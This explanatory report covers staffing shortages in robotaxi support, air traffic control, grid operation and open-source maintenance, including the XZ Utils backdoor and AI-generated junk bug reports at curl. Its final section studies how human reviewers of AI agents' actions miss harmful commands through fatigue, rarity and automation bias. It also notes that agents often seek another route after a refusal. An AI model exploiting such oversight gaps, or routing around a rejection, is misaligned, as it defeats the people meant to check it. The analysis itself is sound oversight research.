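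Some companies have described what happens when people are scarce. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can reduce the number of available robotaxis, bring in more staff or move requests to another centre. Aurora's trucks should pull safely off the freeway if nobody answers. Tesla lets staff drive a stuck car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. This could save a recovery crew a trip, but it occupies an operator while they drive. Waymo had a similar tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 had never used it outside training.

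All these companies rely on the car to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually a safe stop by the side of the road. But a stop that is safe for the passengers can still block an ambulance. Smith wants the engineering standard for automated driving to set minimum requirements for this condition. A car at level 4 of that standard must reach the condition without a person's help. Smith says that if a car waits in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs at level 3, where the system may still depend on a person to take over.

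### Why controllers are hard to replace

A robotaxi company can train new assistants fairly quickly; Motional's training takes about 60 days. Hiring and training a US air traffic controller can take two to six years, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025). An applicant without experience must pass an aptitude test and medical and security checks, spend four to six months at an academy in Oklahoma City, and then train on the job at a control facility. For some applicants, the medical clearance alone can take two years.

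The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employed 13,164 air traffic controllers at the end of fiscal year 2025, including trainees at its facilities, about 6% fewer than in 2015. Flights rose by about 10% between 2015 and 2024. GAO traces the shortage to government shutdowns and spending cuts that interrupted hiring, and to the pandemic, when the FAA's academy closed for four months and training slowed or stopped at many facilities. The FAA also failed to foresee how many controllers would leave and how quickly traffic would recover.

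Hiring more people eases shortages only slowly. In *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, the FAA plans to hire 6,900 controllers over three years but expects the number of fully certified controllers to grow by only 618, from 10,694 to 11,312. Many of the recruits will still be in training by then, and many others will have left. Of the 1,711 people the FAA expects to lose in fiscal year 2026, 951 are trainees.

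Controllers are also certified for a specific facility and must retrain when they move. In April 2026, about 1,000 people who had been certified at one facility were retraining at another. An experienced controller from Denver therefore cannot fill a gap in New York right away, and the transfer leaves a gap in Denver.

Trainee controllers learn by handling real traffic, and short staffing makes this training harder. A facility can use trainees to fill the positions they already know, but the FAA notes that regular use of trainees this way delays their full certification. The facility then stays short of certified controllers for longer and keeps using trainees to fill the gaps.

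### Overtime, combined positions and the staffing target

Facilities have mostly made up for missing controllers with overtime. The overtime rate rose from 1.7% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2025, when overtime cost $259 million. The FAA accepts some overtime for illness or bad weather, but it describes recent levels as far beyond reasonable use and warns that chronic overtime causes fatigue and burnout and drives people to leave.

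A tower short of controllers can instead combine positions during a shift. At a busy airport, a "local" controller handles the runways and the airspace around them, while a "ground" controller directs aircraft and vehicles on the taxiways. One person can do both jobs when traffic is light, but must then follow two radio conversations and keep track of both areas, with no colleague at the next position to notice a mistake.

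The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) reports that 31% of facilities were more than 10% below the FAA's staffing standard in fiscal year 2024. The study committee worried that controllers there would work too many hours, or would handle combined positions without an assistant when having one would be a sensible precaution. Fatigue also comes from schedules in which successive shifts start earlier and earlier, leaving too little time to sleep, and filling every vacancy would not by itself fix this.

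The evidence that the shortage has made flying more dangerous is mixed. The rate at which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow was 17% lower in fiscal year 2023 than the 2017–2019 average, and the most serious runway incidents were about as frequent as before the pandemic. But the FAA issued a safety alert in February 2023 out of concern about a rise in serious close calls. The committee declined to draw conclusions about accident risk from the published data. Accidents involving controllers are rare, and controllers may keep the error rate down for years by working harder while becoming more exhausted.

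In 2026 the FAA set a new national target of 12,563 controllers, after lowering its "availability factor" from 2.14 to 1.87. The agency multiplies the number of controllers needed on duty by this factor to get the number it must employ. To keep 100 people on duty, it would now employ 187 instead of 214. The additional employees allow for leave, training and other work away from traffic. The FAA considers the new factor a more accurate measure of the time controllers are available.

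With the old factor, the same traffic forecast would give a target of about 14,400. The FAA had around 11,000 certified controllers in April 2026, so the change cuts the apparent shortage from about 3,400 to 1,600. That reduction is nearly three times what the three years of hiring would achieve. The lower target could still be right, since an inflated one would waste money and scarce training places. Overtime would be a good test, because if facilities reach their new targets and overtime stays near 7%, the targets are too low.

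The FAA also argues that it could get more from its current staff. Controllers spent an average of 4.01 hours of an eight-hour shift handling traffic in 2025, down from 4.68 in 2008. Managers still draw up schedules by hand, even though a National Academies committee recommended scheduling software in 2014. Raising the average to five hours would add about 25% to capacity, which in theory is enough to meet the target.

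However, five hours would be more than in any year since 2008. Some of the time away from traffic is probably waste that better schedules could remove, but some is a reserve that lets a facility deal with a late rush or an emergency. Long periods of work without a break also cause fatigue. An average also doesn't show when the spare time occurs, and a controller with little to do at ten in the morning does not help the tower at 11:30 at night.

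### The LaGuardia collision

At about 11:37 p.m. on 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck that was crossing the runway. Both pilots died, and 39 people went to hospital. The NTSB published a preliminary report in April. The board has not determined what caused the accident, and such investigations usually take about a year, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Communication failures played role in deadly crash at LaGuardia, NTSB says*.

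Two controllers were on duty in the tower. One handled the runways, and the other was in charge of the shift and dealt with aircraft on the ground. When a United Airlines flight declared an emergency because an odour was making flight attendants ill, the controller in charge began coordinating the response, and the runway controller took over the ground radio frequency as well.

CNN's *Firefighter heard ‘stop stop stop’ before deadly LaGuardia collision* gives the NTSB's timeline. The runway controller cleared the jet to land at 11:35:07. At 11:37:04, when the jet was about 130 feet above the ground, the controller allowed the fire trucks heading for the United flight to cross the jet's runway. Within about eleven seconds the controller realised the danger and called "stop". A firefighter in the lead truck heard the first call but did not realise it was for his crew until they were on the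 runway. The jet hit the truck about nine seconds after the first call.

Two automatic safeguards might have prevented this. One was a set of red lights in the taxiway that warned vehicles not to enter the runway, and they were still on when the truck approached. One former airline pilot said the crew should have stopped for the lights even though the controller had cleared them (WTOP News, *Key takeaways from a report into the deadly plane crash at LaGuardia*, 2026). An accident expert said the lights may have been hard to see on a dark night with wet pavement.

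The other safeguard, a surveillance system meant to alert controllers when vehicles and aircraft are about to collide, raised no alarm. The fire trucks had no transponders to transmit their positions to the system, and their radar images intermittently merged on the display. The FAA had urged airports in May 2025 to fit such vehicles with transponders. Busy controllers therefore also lacked a warning that could have made up for a missed detail, although investigators have yet to establish whether an alert would have prevented the crash.

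These facts also don't show whether more staff would have prevented the crash. In September 2025, LaGuardia had 32 certified controllers against a target of 37, plus seven previously certified elsewhere who were still training there. By headcount it was far from the worst-staffed tower; Newark's had 24 against a target of 38. The NTSB found that two controllers were on duty, as scheduled, and AP's *Seconds before LaGuardia crash, controller cleared the fire truck* (2026) notes that this is common for a late shift. The FAA has required at least two controllers overnight since 2018, after several fell asleep while working alone.

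That minimum protects against one person falling asleep, but it leaves little room for an emergency because a team of two loses half its capacity when one of them must deal with something else. Delays had also pushed the number of flights after 10 p.m. to more than double the schedule. Between 10 p.m. and the crash, 70 flights took off or landed, compared with an average of 53.

The tower's rules may have required the two jobs to stay separate. Claims Journal's *LaGuardia Controller Staffing May Have Violated Procedures Night of Collision, Document Shows* (2026) describes a 2023 document that bars staff from combining the tower's positions until midnight or 90 minutes into the shift, whichever is later. People familiar with the document said it still applied. The airport had adopted such a rule after a 1997 collision between a private jet and a vehicle. A rule that keeps two positions separate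 works only if there are enough staff to fill both when an emergency draws someone away.

In August 2026 it emerged that two other controllers had left work before the crash. Funk's *2 LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work an hour early* cites a source who said the two could lose their jobs, and CBS News' *LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work early before deadly collision* cites a government source for their early departure. *What to know about FAA moves to fire two controllers* (Larson, Robbins and Rose, 2026) connects the case to a wider argument about staffing and a practice controllers call the "early shove". To judge how much their absence mattered, investigators would need to establish whether the two would still have been on duty at 11:37 and what work they would have been doing.

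Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, had warned in March against blaming the controllers or their supposed distraction. She said they had a heavy workload and that major accidents rarely have a single cause. The known facts fit that view, since traffic was heavy, one controller was busy with an emergency, and the warning system could not identify the trucks. The NTSB has not yet said how much each factor contributed.

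### When air traffic has to stop

If a facility has too few controllers, the FAA can reduce the number of flights it handles. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, controller absences reportedly increased, and airlines cancelled or delayed many flights, which left the remaining controllers with fewer aircraft to watch.

The most drastic measure is a nationwide ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off. Those already in the air still need controllers until they land, so the workload takes hours to fall. The FAA ordered a ground stop on 13 November 2026 because of a communications failure, not a lack of controllers. It led to more than 18,000 cancellations, according to AVweb's *Duffy to Testify Before Senate on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Such disruption gives managers a reason to rely on overtime and combined positions for as long as they can.

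Maintenance had caused the failure. According to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), the head of the FAA told Congress that a contractor's technician was installing a router in Arkansas without knowing that the main fibre-optic line had a fault. In this account, the technician forced the change through, which flooded the network with signals over a backup copper line and shut it down. The contractor blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Under either explanation, controllers across the country could do nothing about the failure, however many were on duty.

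### New York's grid operators in 2020

Power grid operators cannot pause operations the way air traffic controllers can with a ground stop. Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment, so somebody has to watch it day and night. In March 2020, the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the state's high-voltage grid, faced the risk that COVID-19 would spread through its control room and leave too few people to watch the grid.

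NYISO asked for volunteers to live at work. According to NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026), 37 people did so: 31 grid operators, two managers, two facilities staff and two caterers. They tested negative for the virus and moved into trailers at its two control centres on 23 March. The group at the main centre worked nights and the group at the second worked days. They stayed for about eight weeks, and visiting families had to remain on the other side of the gates.

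Splitting the operators between two sites meant that an infection at one would not automatically reach the other. It also put the second control centre, which many companies would keep in reserve for a fire or a flood, into daily use. The arrangement protected the operators NYISO already had, because replacing them in time was unrealistic.

A qualified engineer could not have taken over at short notice, because knowledge of how a particular grid behaves takes years to build. The two operators who recall the period had each worked there since 1998. Operators at other companies might have known the general work, but not New York's grid, and their own control rooms needed them too. Outsiders could also have brought in the virus.

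The grid still needed experienced operators when demand fell in spring 2020. With offices and shops closed, daytime demand dropped to levels that one operator said he had never seen. Voltage can rise too high when demand is low and power stations keep running, so operators had to concentrate on keeping it within limits. A newcomer would have faced this unusual problem without knowing how the grid normally behaves.

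The grid kept running, but this does not prove that the isolation was necessary, since nobody knows how many operators would have fallen ill at home. The account also comes from NYISO itself. Still, it shows how much an employer may need to do for a small group of specialists. Housing them for eight weeks required trailers, meals, medical tests and people willing to leave their families for an unknown length of time, and an employer could hardly do this every winter.

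### Shortages, time limits and fallbacks

The three operations need different kinds of spare capacity because their shortages develop at different speeds.

| | Robotaxis | Air traffic control | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the shortage | Many cars need help at once | Years of interrupted hiring, slow training and thin shifts | Illness could remove many operators at once |
| Time to respond to trouble | Seconds to minutes before a stopped car blocks traffic | Seconds at a runway, hours when planning traffic | Seconds to minutes for some faults |
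| Time to add capable staff | About two months of training at one company | Two to six years | Probably years for full experience |
| Main fallback | Pull over and suspend service | Delay or cancel flights | Protect the operators and use a second control centre |

More hiring would help air traffic control most, because its shortage is long-lasting and officials can measure it years ahead. Hiring has to start well before the shortage is visible, since a controller hired today may not be certified until 2030. A permanent robotaxi staff large enough for a citywide blackout would be idle on almost all other days. A robotaxi company can do more by making its cars less likely to need help at the same time, and by stopping new trips as soon as the queue of cars waiting for help starts to grow. New York's grid operator had enough staff at the start and needed to keep them healthy.

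Fallbacks need staff too. Waymo's cars could stop without help, but people then had to collect at least 63 of them. Controllers must still land the aircraft already flying when a ground stop begins. NYISO's 31 operators needed six other people to live on site with them. A staffing plan that covers only the operators will therefore leave out some of the people needed in an emergency, such as tow-truck drivers and cooks.

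## Open-source software that depends on one or two maintainers

Software can go without a maintainer for years before its users notice. Open-source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and change, is especially exposed to this. Volunteers maintain much of it in their spare time, and companies build products on it without employing them or even knowing who they are. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of OpenSSL, an encryption library that two-thirds of web servers used. It had a single maintainer until 2014, when a serious fault in it turned out to affect millions of sites.

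### How the truck factor works

The truck factor is the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave a project without enough knowledge to continue. The name comes from imagining that a truck hits them, though most developers leave for more ordinary reasons, such as a new job or a loss of interest.

Avelino and colleagues estimate a project's truck factor from its commits, which are saved changes to the code. A program scores how well each developer knows each file. Developers score higher if they created the file or made many of the changes to it, and lower if other people made most of the changes. Those with the highest scores are the file's main authors. The program then removes the person who is a main author of the most files, then the next, and so on until more than half the files have no main author left. The number of people removed is the truck factor, and "key developers"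 in this report means those people.

Suppose a project has 100 files with one main author each. Ana is the main author of 45, Ben of 20, and seven other people of five each. Without Ana, 55 files still have their main author. Without Ben as well, only 35 do, which is fewer than half, so the truck factor is two. If Ana rewrites six of Ben's files and becomes their main author, she has 51 and the truck factor falls to one, although the same nine people still work on the project.

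The truck factor calculation gives a file of menu labels the same weight as the file that checks passwords. It also covers only writing code, although a project needs people to answer users, review other people's changes and publish new versions. A project with a truck factor of five may have only one person with the password for publishing. The calculation doesn't account for exhaustion either, because a maintainer who is about to quit counts in full until the commits stop.

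The danger can also be smaller than a low truck factor suggests. Some developers told Avelino and colleagues that a low truck factor mattered little for their projects because a company paid for the work and could assign someone else. Even then, the replacement would need time to learn the code.

### How often projects lose everyone who knows the code

Avelino and colleagues started with the 500 most popular projects in each of six programming languages on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. They removed some projects, including those with too little history, which left 1,932. The truck factor was one in 57% of these projects and two in another 25%. In 315 projects, or 16%, all the key developers had left at least once. Of those, 128 (41%) recovered, meaning at least one new key developer took over after the most recent loss.

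Recovery usually left projects fragile, since 86% of those that recovered had gained only one new key developer. In about half of the recovered projects, everyone who took over had already contributed before the loss. Of the 33 successors who answered a survey, more than half had stepped in because they used the software. Their most common obstacle was lack of time, followed by lack of access to the main repository, sometimes because the people who could grant it had disappeared.

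*Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024), a much larger replication, found far more losses. It applied the same truck-factor program to 36,464 projects, of which 89.65% had lost all their key developers at least once. Only 27.07% of those recovered, so about 65% of all the projects had lost their key developers and never recovered, compared with about 10% in the original study.

The gap is partly due to the studies' choice of projects. Nourry and colleagues included any project with at least ten contributors and 20 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The projects in the original study, by Avelino and colleagues, typically had thousands of stars, and a popular project has more users who might take it over. Avelino and colleagues also left out projects whose descriptions said they were no longer maintained.

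The two studies also had different rules for deciding that a developer had left. The original study counted a developer as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent one. If a sole maintainer stops work and nobody else contributes, the most recent commit is the maintainer's own, so under this rule the maintainer never left and the project does not count as abandoned. Nourry and colleagues instead counted a developer as gone after a year without commits, so their rule also detects projects where all commits have stopped.

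Their rule probably also mistakes some long breaks for departures. When Avelino and colleagues tested cut-offs, they found that 18% of key developers had at some point gone more than a year between commits and then come back. The 89.65% figure is therefore likely to be somewhat too high, and the 16% figure is likely to be too low because it misses projects that died. Neither group tried both rules on the same projects, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the rules and how much from the choice of projects.

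The studies even differ on which projects recover. In the original, the recovered projects were younger when they lost their key developers, at a median of three years compared with four for the rest, but in the replication they were older, so a project's age is a poor guide to whether someone will rescue it.

The full title of the replication calls it a myth that losing core developers is a critical issue. Its results don't support this, because nearly three-quarters of the affected projects never recovered, and the text describes core developers as vital. The title still has some merit, because if nine projects in ten go through such a loss and open-source software as a whole keeps working, the typical loss cannot be a disaster. Many of these projects are small, and their users can switch to something else or keep using the last version. But neither study measured what happened to users,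 and the projects that warrant concern are not the typical ones.

### Packages that thousands of others need

Most programs rely on packages, which are pieces of code that other people maintain. A developer who wants to draw charts may install a charting package, which needs another package to read dates, which needs a third to handle time zones. If the time-zone package has a security flaw and nobody is left to fix it, the flaw can reach every program that uses it, directly or through other packages. The developers of those programs could repair their own copies, but many of them have never heard of the package.

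Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, model this for the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public collection of packages for the Python programming language. They calculate a package's impact as

impact = change in its maintenance score × number of packages that rely on it

The count of packages that rely on a package includes those that rely on it indirectly, and the package itself. The maintenance score runs from 0 to 10 and reflects recent activity, such as commits in the past 90 days. The model sets this score to 0 to simulate neglect. If a package's score is 8, the impact would be −40,000 with a count of 5,000 and −40 with a count of five.

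In February 2026 the index held 718,750 packages with usable data. About 80% of the total impact came from 730 of them (0.1%), both when the model simulated neglect and when it raised every score to 10. Tsakpinis and colleagues count 311 of the 730 (42.6%) as having a single maintainer. The count is rough because it is based on who owns each project's GitHub page. A project on one person's page may have several helpers, and an organisation with 50 members may leave all the work to one of them.

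The 80% figure describes the network of dependencies, not observed failures. The model assumes that neglect of a package equally affects every package that depends on it, even indirectly. It also gives a low score to a finished package that rarely needs changes, although its users may be safe for years.

The model is more convincing as a guide to where help should go. GitHub Sponsors, a scheme for donating to developers, had reached the owners of 20,433 packages, but these accounted for only about 28% of the possible improvement, compared with 80% for the 730 packages. Nearly all of the 730 listed a contact address, but only about a third had a donation link, so a company that wanted to support one would often have to write to the maintainer and ask what would help.

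This also explains why most losses can be harmless while a few are serious. A package chosen at random is very unlikely to be one of the 730. But if one of the 311 sole maintainers stopped work, thousands of other projects might need to replace the package or maintain it themselves.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

A tired maintainer can be a security risk even before leaving a project. XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools that comes with most Linux systems, and for years one volunteer maintained it largely alone. A contributor, probably using a false name, sent in useful changes over about two years. Meanwhile, other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed the maintainer to share control. He eventually let the contributor publish new versions, and in early 2024 the contributor released versions with a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers.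 An engineer investigating slow logins found it by chance that March, before most Linux systems had adopted those versions.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats*, describe the case as a multi-year social engineering attack that exploited community trust and maintainer fatigue. Accepting help was a reasonable decision for an overworked volunteer, and anyone worried about the project's truck factor would have advised it.

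No one can tell such an attacker from a genuine successor by looking at activity records. In 41% of the recovered projects that Avelino and colleagues studied, everyone who took over had made their first commit after the original developers left. As far as anyone knows, these newcomers were genuine, but an attacker who did two years of good work would have had a similar record. Making newcomers wait longer for control gives some protection, but lack of access was already one of the main obstacles for genuine successors.

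A better safeguard would be a second person who checks every new version before its release. A project with one maintainer would have to recruit that person, which raises the same question of trust. Companies that rely on the software could lend an employee for the job. An attacker might still fool that employee, but winning over one tired volunteer would no longer be enough.

### AI-generated reports at curl

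A maintainer's workload can also grow while the number of users stays the same. The curl project estimates that its program, which transfers data over the internet, has perhaps 30 billion installations. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security faults. Then AI tools made it easy to write convincing-looking reports, and many people reported faults that did not exist.

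*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) finds that the share of valid bug reports sent to curl fell from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty. If each report takes an hour to check, the time spent per real fault rose from about six hours to between 20 and 30. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, said in etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties* that he had to slow the flood "in order not to drown". The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project had concluded that rewards gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems.

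*You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) explains why such a flood was rare before. Preparing a contribution took enough effort that many people never finished one. Maintainers could also take a submission as a sign that its author cared about the project, so even a weak one might be worth an hour of their help. With AI, a submission can take a few minutes to produce, so it no longer shows much about the person who sent it, but helping that person still takes the maintainer an hour.

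Afroz and colleagues looked for the same pressure in 294 widely used projects. They used weekly figures from 2023 and 2024 to predict 2025, then compared the prediction with the actual figures. The projects received 6.8% more pull requests (proposed changes for a maintainer to accept or reject) than predicted. The overall acceptance rate was about 1% below the prediction. For people who contributed to a project only once, it was 18% below, or about nine percentage points.

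The increase came to about 520 pull requests a week across all 294 projects, or fewer than two per project, and about 95% of it came from people who contributed more than once. The study's title, which compares the increase to a denial-of-service attack (flooding a website with requests until it stops working), overstates the average. Some projects had much larger increases. Kibana, a tool for displaying data, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025. Afroz and colleagues did not observe who used AI, and they acknowledge that other changes in 2025 could explain part of the result.

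### How projects respond, and the cost to newcomers

Many projects now have rules about AI, and they differ widely. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) analysed the rules of 67 prominent projects and communities. Fourteen mainly refused AI-generated work. Forty accepted it on conditions, such as contributors disclosing their use of AI and taking responsibility for the result. The other 13 mostly applied the same quality standards to all contributions, whether or not people had used AI to make them.

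Some of the rules protect maintainers' time directly. Jaeger, a tool for tracing faults in large systems, limits how many pull requests a new contributor can have open at once. The drawing tool tldraw closes all pull requests from outsiders, and its developers say they will do so until GitHub offers better ways to manage them. Yang and colleagues deliberately chose projects with such rules, which are still uncommon. Robles and German cite a count in which only 118 of 1,000 popular projects had them.

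Afroz and colleagues asked 229 people in open source which measures they would be likely to adopt, and the least demanding were the most popular. About 73% favoured stricter automatic tests, and 71% closing suspicious submissions without review. Only 34% favoured spreading the work of sorting submissions over more people, which is unsurprising because a project with one or two maintainers may have nobody else to do it.

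Closing suspicious submissions unread is likely to harm beginners most, because their first attempts can look as careless as AI-generated ones. Projects often set aside easy tasks, labelled "good first issues", for beginners. In Afroz and colleagues' sources, some mentors said that AI users were taking these tasks, and at least one project had stopped assigning tasks altogether.

Reviews have also become less useful for teaching. A mentor could once tell from a beginner's mistakes what they had misunderstood, and help. AI tools hide these misunderstandings, so the mentor may spend an hour correcting code that the contributor never understood. One reviewer said it felt like doing "free work for robots". If experienced people stop enjoying reviews, projects may lose mentors as well as newcomers.

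Afroz and colleagues warn that projects which shut out newcomers to save time now will have fewer maintainers later. The earlier research on abandoned projects somewhat supports this, since people who arrived after the projects were abandoned helped revive 48% of those that recovered. But the new rules are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on recruitment, and leaving everything open also does harm if it drives away a project's only maintainer.

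Asking contributors to explain their changes may be a good compromise, and 67% of those surveyed said they would be likely to try it. A beginner who has worked on a problem can usually say why the change is needed and what else they tried. Someone who sends AI-generated changes to 50 projects would have to give 50 explanations. They could have an AI write these too, so the check works best as a conversation, which again takes up the maintainer's time.

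### When the reports are right

By spring 2026, curl's problem had shifted from junk reports to the volume of reports. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports had stopped being an issue in March, although almost every report now involved AI. A summary of the post puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%, about what it had been before the flood of junk reports. Willison (2026), a blog that quotes Stenberg at length, says reports were arriving at double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day.

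Ending the bounty probably removed some of the junk reports, but it can't fully explain the improvement. According to the same summary, an informal poll found the same shift to better reports at dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox. Better AI tools would explain why the shift happened at so many projects at once.

These reports make users safer and give maintainers more work. With twice as many reports, and about one in six valid instead of one in twenty or thirty, curl would have roughly six to nine times as many real vulnerabilities to handle. A false report takes only the time needed to reject it, whereas a real one needs a fix, tests and a public announcement. On 5 June 2026 the project had a record 13 vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, and a week later Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, put the number at 18. He was working more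 than ever, and his wife had become worried about his hours.

AI tools have clearly helped curl find faults. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes an interview from before curl removed the bounties, in which Stenberg knew of more than 100 good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. In early June a security engineer from Trail of Bits finished a week-long review of curl's code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. A week later the project had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability. The others still gave the team something to work on, and a person had to classify each one.

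There is less evidence that AI saves maintainers time overall. Robles and German say it can help maintainers sort and assess submissions. In a survey by Afroz and colleagues, 48% of respondents said they would be likely to use an AI reviewer as a first filter, and 39% said they would be unlikely to. One maintainer thought AI models were very poor at spotting other models' work. A filter would also do little for curl now, because most of its work comes from reports that deserve an answer.

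Stenberg cannot reduce the load by ignoring valid reports. Anyone can run the same AI tools on curl's public code, so an attacker may find a fault while the report about it is still unread.

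## Why an overseer who is present can still miss errors

A person with enough time to read every request can still approve a harmful one. Attention fades during a long watch, people tend to miss things that rarely appear, and they defer to machines that are usually right. Psychologists have mostly studied these effects one at a time, in people checking radar displays, X-rays or cockpit instruments. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions all day may experience all three effects at once.

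### Long watches

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before starting to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth, who published his results in 1948, had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours. The pointer moved one step a second, but twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps, and the watcher had to press a key.

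People missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last, so most of the decline in detection came within the first hour. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on visual attention comes from these experiments.

Mackworth also found ways to prevent the decline. People did not get worse if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or if they were told after each double jump whether they had caught it. A telephone call asking the watcher to do even better restored performance for a while, so the watchers could still see the jumps.

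Such quick feedback is hard to provide in real oversight. The experimenter knew when each double jump would come, but a company that knew which of an agent's actions were harmful could block them without human review. The clock test was also duller than most jobs, and a reviewer who reads varied requests may stay alert longer.

### Rare errors

A well-rested person can also miss things because they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task much like screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when only one in 100 did.

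People who rarely find a target learn to stop searching sooner. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that these searchers also wanted stronger evidence before reporting a target, so they raised fewer false alarms. A reviewer with the same habit would let more harmful actions through and wrongly reject fewer safe ones.

Trained professionals can also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added test mammograms to the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where very few women have cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the test cases, but only 12% when they read the same cases in a set where half had cancer.

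Some of the misses in the laboratory were hasty keypresses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the tendency to miss rare targets largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. Wolfe's group later found that allowing corrections did not solve the problem in harder searches. An "undo" button might therefore help a reviewer who clicked too fast, but not one who never saw the error.

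When errors become rarer, reviewers miss a larger share of them but fewer in total. If one in ten of 1,000 of Wolfe's images contains a tool, people miss 16 of the 100 tools. If one in 100 does, they miss three of the ten. If the same pattern held for an AI system, a tenfold drop in its errors would cut the number that get past the reviewer about fivefold. The reviewer would be less useful, but the system as a whole would be safer unless the remaining errors were much worse than the old ones.

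### Machines that are usually right

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead people to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. In a flight-simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), every pilot who received a false engine-fire warning shut the engine down, although in interviews they had insisted that they would only reduce its power to idle.

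In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey explain missed errors largely by where people direct their attention. In a 1993 experiment they discuss, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system looked after the engines. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people caught about a third of its failures. When it alternated between high and low reliability, they caught about 82%. People who only had to monitor the engines caught nearly all the failures. The problem arises when other work competes for attention and the machine seems not to need watching. The review found it in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice does not easily remove it.

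Later experiments with AI advice show the same pattern. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct answer about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the most experienced were right 46% of the time and the least experienced 20%.

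Deferring to a machine is sometimes reasonable. If an AI system is right 99% of the time and a person cannot tell which answers are wrong, that person will do best on average by accepting every answer, but their review then adds no safety.

### What an approval log can hide

Suppose an AI agent asks to take 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and a reviewer approves or rejects each one. The reviewer never rejects a safe action.

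| Share of harmful actions caught | Harmful actions let through | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 99.0% |
| 90% | 1 | 99.1% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.5% |
| 0% | 10 | 100% |

If 1% of actions are harmful and the reviewer's detection rate falls from 90% to 50%, five times as many harmful actions get through, but the approval rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points. Even a reviewer who approves everything unread has an approval rate only one percentage point higher than a perfect reviewer's.

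A manager who noticed that rejections had fallen from nine to five still would not know why. The agent might have improved, since a reviewer who still caught 90% of harmful actions would have rejected about five if the agent had proposed five or six instead of ten. Real reviewers also reject safe actions, perhaps because they would rather do the task another way, and variation in the number of these rejections could easily hide a difference of four.

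To tell whether the agent has improved or the reviewer has got worse, the manager needs to know how many harmful actions the agent proposed, which means rechecking some approved actions or planting known errors. Review times are weaker evidence. If a reviewer takes two seconds to approve an action whether it is simple or complicated, they probably aren't reading it.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny that follows repeated requests for approval. It is common among users of coding agents, which write and run software on a person's computer and may ask permission before each command. Because almost every request is harmless, users learn that reading carefully delays the work and rarely changes their answer.

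*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, but the rate alone doesn't show this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were acceptable. Anthropic also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

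It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. People therefore do push back on some requests, but this doesn't show that they neglect the others. A user may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently, while a command to list the files in a folder gives them little to object to.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make approval decisions, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. Refusing can lead to another request, because agents typically look for a different way to do the task.

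Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is much better evidence of carelessness. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

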